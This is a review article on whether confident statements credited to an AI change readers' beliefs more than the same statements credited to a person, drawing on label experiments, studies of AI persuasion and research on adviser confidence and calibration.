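# Does a confident statement from an AI change beliefs more than the same statement from a person?

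## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have become an everyday source of facts, alongside people and newspapers. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how much a listener's beliefs depend on who is speaking and how sure the speaker sounds. Chatbots complicate both effects because readers already have opinions about machines, such as that they are objective or that they make things up. These opinions may lead readers to respond differently to a confident sentence from a chatbot than to the same sentence from a person.

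Lake Baikal, in Siberia, holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined. A writer can hedge this claim by saying that Baikal "might hold" more water, state it plainly with "holds", or emphasize certainty with "undoubtedly holds". Researchers could show these versions to a group of readers, telling half of them that a chatbot wrote what they are reading and the other half that a person did. They could then test whether the chatbot's confident version changes more minds than the person's.

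### Terms

Register is how a writer words a claim, apart from what the claim says. Here it means how certain the wording sounds, and its three levels are hedged, plain and emphatic. Both plain and emphatic wording count as confident when compared with a hedge. Few experiments vary the register of an AI system. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) found only three papers on how such systems communicate certainty, one of which compared "I'm not sure, but…" with "The answer is…".

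A hedge also carries information, because a writer who knows about lakes and still writes "might" is reporting a doubt. A sensible reader should then change their belief less, so it is no surprise if confident wording persuades more than hedged wording. It is unclear whether this difference grows or shrinks when the writer is an AI.

A source label is what an experimenter tells readers about who wrote a text, whether or not it is true. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told some participants that the text came from an expert AI model and others that it came from a human policy expert.

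Belief change is the difference between a person's rating of a claim before and after a message, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Gallegos and colleagues measured agreement with a policy proposal this way, although such agreement is closer to an attitude than to a factual belief. When a message argues against the claim, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) flips the sign so that movement towards the message's position always counts as positive. A reader who drops from 70 to 58 after an argument against the claim has a belief change of +12.

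Perceived credibility is how accurate or trustworthy people rate a message or its source. Attributed confidence is how sure an observer thinks a speaker or system is, whether or not the words express certainty.

Reliance means acting on advice or agreeing with it, and overreliance means doing so when the advice is wrong. When the advice is a number, researchers often compute the weight on advice:

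(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and had them guess again. They measured the weight each person put on the advice, from 0 if the person ignored it to 1 if they adopted it outright. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when participants thought the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would change their guess to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if they thought it came from people.

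Calibration is how closely a speaker's expressed certainty matches how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who says "almost certainly" a hundred times is well calibrated if ninety-five of those forecasts are right, and overconfident if only sixty are. Measuring belief change alone does not show whether readers were wise to change their minds, because that depends on the source's calibration.

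### The two-by-two design

An experiment could settle this question by varying both the source of a statement (AI or person) and its wording (confident or hedged). Each participant rates how strongly they believe a claim, reads one of the four versions of the statement, chosen at random, and rates the claim again. The confident version is worded the same whether it is attributed to an AI or a person, and so is the hedged version.

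*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) lists three ways researchers have compared AI and human persuaders. Some studies show AI-written and human-written texts without naming the source, some name the true source, and some put different labels on the same text. Only the third design isolates the reader's reaction to the source, because AI-written and human-written texts differ in much more than authorship. The same problem arises with numerical advice, for which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests either deceiving participants about where the advice came from or choosing human advisors whose recommendations happen to match the machine's.

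With the four averages in hand, there are two quite different things to work out, and discussions of AI persuasion often run them together. One is whether a confident AI moves people more than a confident person does. The other is whether confident wording adds more for an AI than for a person. Statisticians call this second quantity an interaction:

(AI confident − AI hedged) − (person confident − person hedged)

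The two can have opposite signs. Here is an invented set of results, in points of belief change:

| | Confident | Hedged | Added by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Person | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| AI's lead over the person | 2 | 6 | −4 |

In this example, the confident AI changes beliefs by 14 − 12 = 2 points more than the confident person. But confidence adds only 2 points for the AI and 6 for the person, so the interaction is (14 − 12) − (12 − 6) = −4. The AI is nearly as persuasive when it hedges, while the person is only half as persuasive. If the two rows were swapped, the confident person would lead by 2 points, and confidence would add 4 points more for the AI.

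This happens because the interaction also equals the AI's lead in the confident column minus its lead in the hedged column, which the bottom row gives as 2 − 6 = −4. The lead among confident messages is therefore only one of the interaction's two terms. It equals the interaction only when hedged messages from an AI and from a person move readers equally, and there is no reason to assume that they do.

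An experiment that varies only the source label fills one column of this table, and one that varies only the wording fills one row, so neither can measure the interaction. Combining rows from two laboratories is risky, since the topics, participants and year will differ along with the source. The full design needs many more participants, because an interaction takes many more to measure than a single gap does. A third rating, taken after the experimenter retracts the claim, would also show how much of the change lasts, since retracted claims often continue to influence people's reasoning (the continued influence effect).

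### Rival predictions

Some researchers expect people to defer to machines. S. Shyam Sundar's *The MAIN Model* (2008) describes a mental shortcut, the "machine heuristic", by which people assume that what a machine does is objective and free of ideology. Sundar used it to explain why readers rated identical news stories higher when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. (Stories supposedly picked by "other users" were rated highest.) Interviews in *When the source is a bot* (2026) found the same shortcut among a dozen users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, one of whom said, "This technology knows everything." Logg and colleagues found that people also deferred to algorithms in their behaviour, and called this algorithm appreciation. They found it in forecasts of song rankings and even of romantic attraction, although the 119 researchers they asked to predict the attraction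 result expected the reverse on average. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* (2019) describes an experiment with 160 people in which those who believed in the machine heuristic were more willing to give a credit card number to an automated travel agent than to a human one, while the type of agent made no difference to those who didn't.

The opposite prediction is that people trust the machine less, which is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants tie a cash bonus either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. The model was more accurate in all five studies, and when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. Participants who had watched the model work still chose it less often than those who had not,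 because they had seen it make mistakes and were quicker to forgive a human's. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human, so people do not simply dislike algorithms. But most people who use chatbots have caught one in an error, which makes them more like the group that had seen the model's mistakes. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected an AI label to help a chatbot argue people out of COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but found that a human label worked better. They suggest that disappointing experiences and bad press may have lowered people's opinion of chatbots, and they doubt that a heuristic from research on news selection applies to conversations with a machine.

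It is also possible that readers judge the argument and mostly ignore who made it. Gallegos and colleagues, who found that their labels made no reliable difference, propose that readers find logical, fact-based text credible whoever wrote it, and that language models mostly write text of that kind. If so, an AI label might make text less persuasive when the model writes in a more personal, human-sounding way. According to established theories of persuasion, the more a topic matters to a reader, the more the argument counts and the less the source does. Ballot and colleagues contrast this with a newer theory, in which readers who care about a topic also treat the source as evidence. The two views lead to different predictions about health advice, where the stakes for the reader are high.

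Only the account on which readers ignore the source makes a firm prediction for the whole table, with no lead for either source and an interaction of zero. Deference and distrust predict which source leads, but predicting the interaction also requires an assumption about how people read a machine's certainty. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports experiments, planned between 2022 and 2024, in which participants watched a person or an artificial agent make choices, mostly about which of two noisy images hid a pattern, and judged how confident that person or agent was. Participants consistently thought the machine was surer, although the two behaved identically. If readers likewise presume that a chatbot is certain, the word "undoubtedly" tells them little new, and the interaction should be negative. But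 a hedge from the chatbot could then surprise them and make it much less persuasive, in which case the interaction should be positive. The results cannot decide between these predictions because the agents in the experiments expressed no confidence in words.

### Why credibility ratings are not enough

In many experiments on AI and human sources, participants rate only how credible, accurate or persuasive a message seems. This is simpler than measuring belief change because it takes one questionnaire after the text and no rating before it, but the results don't show whether the message changed participants' beliefs.

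Credibility ratings and belief change can differ. A reader who already knows about Lake Baikal may rate the sentence as credible and move by zero points. Another reader may say that chatbots are untrustworthy and still go from 40 to 55 because the claim sounded right. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that people can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own stance. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correction for measurement error. That is useful for someone choosing between draft posters for a health campaign, but it means that the ratings account for about 17 percent of the variation in attitudes. An AI label could therefore lower the ratings without changing beliefs.

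Some comparisons of AI and human sources have found differences in how people rate the source but no clear difference on other measures. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) tested people's memory for household scenes with help from an AI or human partner, each of which was right half of the time. Participants rated the AI's memory as more reliable, relative to their own, than the human partner's, but how far their answers followed the partner's showed much the same pattern with both. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge whether online comments contained a fallacy. Average trust was 3.69 under a human label and 2.88 under an AI label, but readers' confidence in their own judgements did not reliably change with the label.

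People's stated confidence can differ from their choices even when money is at stake. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human. General trust is also a poor guide to whether someone will rely on a particular claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) measures trust in AI-generated information separately from reliance on a particular false statement, because someone may trust such information a lot but rely little or not at all on that statement.

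*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) is close to the ideal experiment in some ways. It showed 285 Americans financial advice that varied in style and in the source named beside it, while the facts and the recommendation stayed the same. But the styles differed in tone and reasoning as well as in any certainty they conveyed. Participants gave ten ratings, including how much they intended to trust the advice and rely on it. They did not rate the recommendation itself before and after reading the advice, so their answers cannot fill in the four cells of the table.

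## The same text credited to an AI or to a person

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans one of four short arguments by GPT-4o and varied only what they said about its author. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model and another that it was a human policy expert, describing both as trained in US policy. They told a third group nothing about the author. The arguments supported claims such as "College athletes should be paid salaries" and "Geoengineering poses too many risks and should not be considered" (quoted in Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*). The researchers picked topics on which few people have firm views, had the model argue from evidence and expert opinion, and corrected its factual errors by hand.

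Agreement with the claim rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). True differences within that interval fit the data reasonably well, so an AI advantage of more than about 0.8 points is unlikely here, but a disadvantage as large as 2.89 points, or 30 percent of the average effect, is harder to rule out. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a gap of 3 points, not 1. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). No group read an irrelevant text, so some of the 9.74-point rise may come from participants trying to please the experimenter, but that would apply equally under every label.

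In the AI-label group, 94.6 percent of participants believed the label, compared with 89.3 percent in the human-label group. Excluding the 86 participants who didn't believe it widened the gap to −1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10), a range that includes an AI advantage of at most 0.10 points, although people who disbelieve a label may differ from the rest in other ways. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, with an estimated difference of −3.13 points (−5.80 to −0.46). Age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, and its effect was only just statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI made no reliable difference.

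The four messages were one-sided, so they come closest to the confident column of the two-by-two table. They changed beliefs about 1 point less when credited to an AI than when credited to a person.

### Arguing against beliefs people already hold

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasion between arguments credited to an AI and to an "expert". The arguments attacked things people believed, a case where they may care more about the source. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds of chat. Half the participants thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence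 in the other beliefs by about 5. The model wrote in either a neutral or a more human-like style, which also made no significant difference.

The paper also reports a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. The data favored the model that ignored label and style by a factor of about 518,000. This is weaker evidence about the label than it looks, because the other model had six extra terms (label, style, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief) and the factor measures the evidence against all six together.

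The human label in this experiment was also fairly weak, since an "expert" need not be human. When participants in the expert group later wrote about the conversation, 45 percent described a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out under the expert label (47.5 percent against 42.7), but the result held even when the researchers assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their mind. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that source effects may matter elsewhere but were not the limiting factor in this setting. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, too, a misleading article influenced people's reasoning whether its byline named a human or an AI.

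In *Artificial Influence*, 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. They thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29 percent of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the drop in certainty was significantly larger under the expert label but not under the ChatGPT label.

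Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, describes this work and concludes that people still prefer messages from a human expert. That may be right, but the expert and ChatGPT were each compared with the fellow respondent, not with each other. The expert's advantage over the respondent could be just large enough to be statistically significant, and ChatGPT's just too small, even if the expert and ChatGPT hardly differ. It is more telling that participants who thought of AI as objective or knowledgeable were no more responsive to the ChatGPT label than others, since they should have been if the machine heuristic were at work.

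In the study with the largest label effect on belief, people changed their minds less when they thought they were talking to an AI, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had expected. The researchers recruited people with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and had a final sample of 554. Participants in the two label groups debated a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, for three rounds. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they thought they were talking to a person, a difference of 5.88 points (2.58 to 9.17). The supposed person was presented as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, so medical expertise cannot explain the difference. Participants rated this person as more neutral than the AI, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains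 much of the difference.

Some of the gap probably arose because the researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left 182. The doubters may have been harder to persuade in general. If they had been kept and had changed their views as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 5.9. If they hadn't changed their views at all, it would have been less than 2. The "person" also came with a backstory, artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes, so the two groups differed in slightly more than the label. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the small, uncertain difference in Gallegos and colleagues' data.

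### Rating the text or its source

Experiments that ask for ratings find label effects more often. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, had GPT-4 write arguments of about 100 words on invented subjects, so that nobody could have an opinion beforehand. One subject was a stomach drug called Celunova. The arguments appeared inside short dialogues: Diane shows Robert a post recommending Celunova, and the participants, 199 people in Britain, estimate from 0 to 100 how likely Robert is to take it. These are the average estimates:

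| Supposed author | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert (such as a doctor) | 77 | 69 | 73 |
| Average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |

The gaps reach 21 points, far more than in any of the experiments on belief. In health, even an average citizen did better than an AI trained on medical data, while in politics the average citizen's lead over either AI was not statistically reliable. But the participants were guessing how Robert would react, and someone can expect him to dismiss a machine's recommendation and still find it convincing themselves, so the table measures something closer to AI's reputation than to its influence.

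*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) asked people for their own opinion of the advice, although the patients were again fictional. In July 2025, 1,502 Americans read advice about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing, credited to a licensed nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice's average credibility rating was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*). Participants were also more willing to say that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice.

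The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. In the cholesterol and chest-pain scenarios, half the participants read advice that fitted common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read advice that was just as accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice averaged 3.12, compared with 3.46 for the unsurprising advice. A label may therefore matter less than whether a claim already sounds right to the reader. Not everyone preferred the human, either. Participants who had more doubts about conventional medicine found the AI nurse more competent and Nurse Dobson less competent.

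A human label can also make bad reasoning look better. In January 2026, the 505 participants in *Label Over Logic?* each rated the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep a custom because it is old. Sound comments got similar ratings regardless of the credited author. Fallacious ones averaged 2.53 under the AI label, 3.35 under the human label and 2.40 with no label, so it seems the human label raised the ratings and the AI label had little effect. Participants who saw a label that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, and the researchers suspect that they read less critically. These ratings only measure how logical people found an argument, though, and people can spot a fallacy in an argument and still agree with its conclusion.

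In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) report an experiment from spring 2024 in which 433 people in China saw eight social media posts about food safety and disease. GPT-4 had written all eight, four from accurate science and four from debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and, according to the paper's estimates, raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points. Readers rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones when neither carried the warning, but this difference disappeared among posts that did.

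Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective, as the machine heuristic predicts, but made accurate explanations seem cold. That difference is odd, because the false posts offered explanations too. The label may instead have made it harder for readers to tell the posts apart, so that they rated all the labelled posts similarly. The study used only four false posts, and the label's effect on them differed between the two topics, so I would want to see the result repeated with more material before relying on it.

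### Why the results differ

Differences in what the studies measured don't explain all of these results. An AI label can make a text look worse without making it less convincing, and *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) fits that explanation, since labels lowered ratings of accuracy and had limited effects beyond that. But Gallegos and colleagues found that labels made no reliable difference to accuracy ratings either, and Ballot and colleagues found a gap in belief.

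In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-made images also lowered belief in the claims behind the images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That makes sense, because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, while an argument for paying college athletes contains the same reasons whoever wrote it.

Topic might explain some of the rest. Ballot and colleagues cite research in which people are warier of machines in health care than elsewhere. Teigen and colleagues found a wider gap between the human expert and the trained AI in health (19 points) than in finance (14) or politics (11), but with 199 participants, that ordering could be due to chance. *Label Over Logic?* deliberately used comments from neutral areas, such as culture and digital rights, and the label still had a large effect.

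The wording of the label probably matters more. Gallegos and colleagues gave the human and the AI the same expertise and found almost no gap. Landrum and colleagues compared chatbots with a licensed nurse, so their human label also included a qualification. In *Label Over Logic?*, participants rated fallacies labeled "written by human with AI assistance" as highly as those credited to a human alone (3.37), and rated those credited to an AI with human assistance about as low as those credited to an AI alone (2.59). They took the first label to mean human ideas polished by an AI, and the second to mean AI ideas refined by a human. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* similarly attributes readers' doubts to their assumption that an AI did all the work. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot persuades people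 less once they hear that it is politically biased.

An "AI" label can suggest an expert system, a biased one or a machine that nobody supervised, and readers respond to whichever they have in mind, and perhaps also to how sure they imagine the author to be. They probably rely on such cues most when the text offers little else, which would explain why labels made so little difference to the evidence-heavy arguments used by Gallegos and by Boissin. This doesn't easily explain the result from Ballot and colleagues, in which trainees with no relevant expertise were more persuasive than the AI with much the same arguments. Their experiment is the most recent of the four on belief, which fits their suggestion that people have grown warier of chatbots.

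None of the four studies found that a text changed beliefs reliably more when it was credited to an AI than when it was credited to a person. The estimates range from no clear difference to about 6 points less change with the AI label. Research on algorithm appreciation suggests that people defer to machines, but that deference does not seem to extend to written arguments.

### When AI and people write their own arguments

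All this concerns identical text. In ordinary life, an AI and a person asked the same question write different answers, and the AI's total lead then has two parts:

AI's lead = effect of the text + effect of the label

The effect of the text is how much more the AI's answer changes readers' beliefs than the person's answer does when both are labeled as human-written. The effect of the label is how much more or less the AI's answer changes beliefs when readers are told that an AI wrote it. If the AI's text moves readers 5 points more and the AI label reduces that by 1 point, the AI's answer still moves them 4 points more than the person's.

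Older comparisons show little overall difference. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did about equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. The average difference could be near zero because AI text is more persuasive but labelling it as AI makes it less so. These averages also include models much weaker than today's.

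Newer models have become more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and paid humans argued for British policy positions in live text chats. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, randomly chosen laypeople raised participants' agreement by 4.7 points, and the AI raised it by 8.2 points more than the laypeople did. The AI also beat the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000.

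The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters went on to make 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could have been chance. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6).

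This suggests that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information in the time available. Slowing the AI down may also have made it seem more human, since a 300-word reply that appears within a second reveals that a machine wrote it. But that could explain the result only if people were persuaded more when they could tell they were talking to an AI, and there is no sign of that in the label experiments.

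AI's lead extends to decisions about money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied a choice that has a right answer. Participants decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent. For any given amount invested, the better fund is the same however the index performs. Before any growth, someone who invests 45 units keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 with the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with the second. For someone who invests 100 units, the second fund is better, by 91.2 to 89.2.

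An adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant, then promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. In one version the chatbot supposedly belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that the bank might profit from their choice. The human advisers earned a commission of £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, and investors knew that their adviser stood to earn a bonus. This is how many investors chose the better fund:

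| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better fund. The chatbot was therefore very good at helping people and equally good at misleading them, and the human advisers were weaker at both. The researchers also tested a smaller group of professional financial advisers, who narrowed the gap with the chatbot but did not close it. Mentioning the bank's interest made no detectable difference, so even a label that gives people a reason to be suspicious does not always have that effect.

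Investors knew whether their adviser was a chatbot or a person, so the chatbot's lead includes any effect of the label. Greubel and colleagues looked for the source of the lead in the transcripts. Chatbots and people exchanged similar numbers of messages, used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often, so greater decisiveness is an unlikely explanation. The chatbot's replies were longer and more analytical, but this accounted for little of the gap. A persuasiveness score for each conversation accounted for considerably more, but GPT-5 mini produced those scores and may give higher scores to writing like its own. The chatbot may also have been better at working out the fees. It picked the right fund 99 percent of the time when the researchers asked it to, and a human adviser who cannot do the arithmetic will struggle to explain it.

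An AI can thus persuade more than a person even if readers give it no extra credit for being an AI. If chatbots write more confidently than people do, and confidence persuades, that wording will make their text more persuasive whether it is credited to an AI or to a person. These experiments cannot show how large that effect is, because none of them varied the confidence of the wording while keeping the content the same.

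## Confident and hedged statements by people

Psychologists have long studied the effect of confidence in human advisers by keeping the advice the same and varying how sure the adviser sounds. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely a series of stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other predicted the same direction for each stock but with 15 percentage points more confidence, giving an 80 percent chance of a rise where the first gave 65 percent, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference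 for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

Price and Stone attributed this choice to a shortcut they called the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, the adviser's confidence even affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

There is another way to read the result. Because the two advisers always leaned the same way, the overconfident one came closer to the outcome on the 18 stocks they got right and was further off only on the other 6. A student keeping score stock by stock would have seen the overconfident adviser win three times out of four. Suppose one adviser always says 75 percent and the other always says 90. Their average squared errors, a common way to score forecasts, are:

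(18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) ÷ 24 = 0.19

(18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90²) ÷ 24 = 0.21

A lower score is better, so the 90 percent adviser is worse overall despite winning most rounds. Some students may have been counting the rounds each adviser won, which is a different mistake from treating confidence as knowledge.

The heuristic is often sensible. In experiments by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), real advisers reported how confident they were and earned a reward when the person they advised got the answer right. Both sides knew the advisers had reason to be honest, and the more confident advisers did tend to be more accurate. But as Sah and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell whether confidence alone persuaded anyone. Confidence is also not always a good guide to accuracy. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, Wixted and Wells found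 that an eyewitness's confidence is informative when the witness first identifies a suspect, but not at trial, after repeated identifications may have inflated it.

### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how an error affects a confident witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions wrongly claimed that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. An unsure prosecution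 witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

Each version had only about a dozen students, but the reversal appeared again in a second experiment, in which 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, they believed the unsure witness more.

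MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people take confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they learn something about the speaker's calibration. A speaker who says "I'm certain" and is wrong shows listeners that their certainty is a poor sign of accuracy, whereas one who says "I think" has already told listeners they might be wrong. Young children don't seem to make this inference. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only adults found speakers less credible when their confidence didn't match their accuracy.

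### When checking is costly

The people in the witness experiments learned about the error without any effort. Sah and colleagues varied how easy it was to find out whether an adviser was wrong. Their participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs by spreading percentages over 14 ten-pound bands. They then saw which band an adviser favoured and how sure the adviser was, and could revise their guess. Accurate guesses earned tickets for a prize draw. The confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average, and the unsure ones 30 percent. Some advisers of each type were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five.

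In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They then judged five more without feedback, and for these every adviser was right but gave no confidence rating. At the end, participants rated the confident adviser above the unsure one when both had been right from the start (4.00 against 3.67 out of 5), but below when both had been wrong about the first five (2.23 against 2.84). Confidence had no reliable effect on how far participants moved their guesses, but accuracy did. Over the first five photographs, the average weight on advice was 0.85 for accurate advisers and 0.50 for inaccurate ones.

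In the second experiment, with 377 participants, some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none and some could buy it for one ticket per photograph. This is the weight they put on the advice:

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

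The difference under free feedback could be chance, but the other two were statistically significant. The researchers analysed the three groups separately, so there is better evidence that confidence persuades people who lack feedback than that feedback removes the effect. Participants without feedback had little besides the adviser's confidence to judge by, since the researchers had also told them that the adviser had seen a full-body picture.

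Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. Of the participants who could buy feedback, 53 percent of those with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often they bought it. People therefore follow wrong advice more closely when the adviser is confident, and fewer of them look for evidence that it is wrong.

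This barely showed in the ratings. Participants without feedback rated the confident adviser only 0.34 points more credible than the unsure one on a five-point scale. They also rated a confident, accurate adviser much lower than did participants who could see that the adviser was right (3.54 against 4.41), yet they followed the advice just as closely.

### Confidence in words and confidence in posture

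Some confident speakers stay popular even after people have seen that they were wrong. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) suspected that this depends on whether the speakers had expressed their confidence in words. They asked 444 people to choose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. Half read statements in which one candidate was confident of having beaten the vast majority in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. The other half watched short videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly while the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

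At first, 68 percent of those who read the statements and 69 percent of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate dropped to 40 percent among the readers but was still 67 percent among the viewers. A smaller repetition with a different quiz had similar results.

Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since nobody can prove that a loud voice was a claim about a quiz score. In a later experiment, a confident manner did count against the speaker when it was clearly about a claim that turned out to be false. The comparison of statements tested more than tone, though, because the cautious candidate had correctly predicted a below-average score, and participants who switched were also rewarding that accuracy. The witness experiments isolate tone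 better because both speakers made the same mistake.

### Not all hedges are alike

Sah's unsure adviser hedged with a number, but people mostly hedge with words, and some words express much more doubt than others. On a scale developed at the CIA, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 90 percent and "likely" about 75. Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, note that earlier experiments often mixed strong and weak hedges, which may be why some found that hedging makes a message less persuasive and others found no effect.

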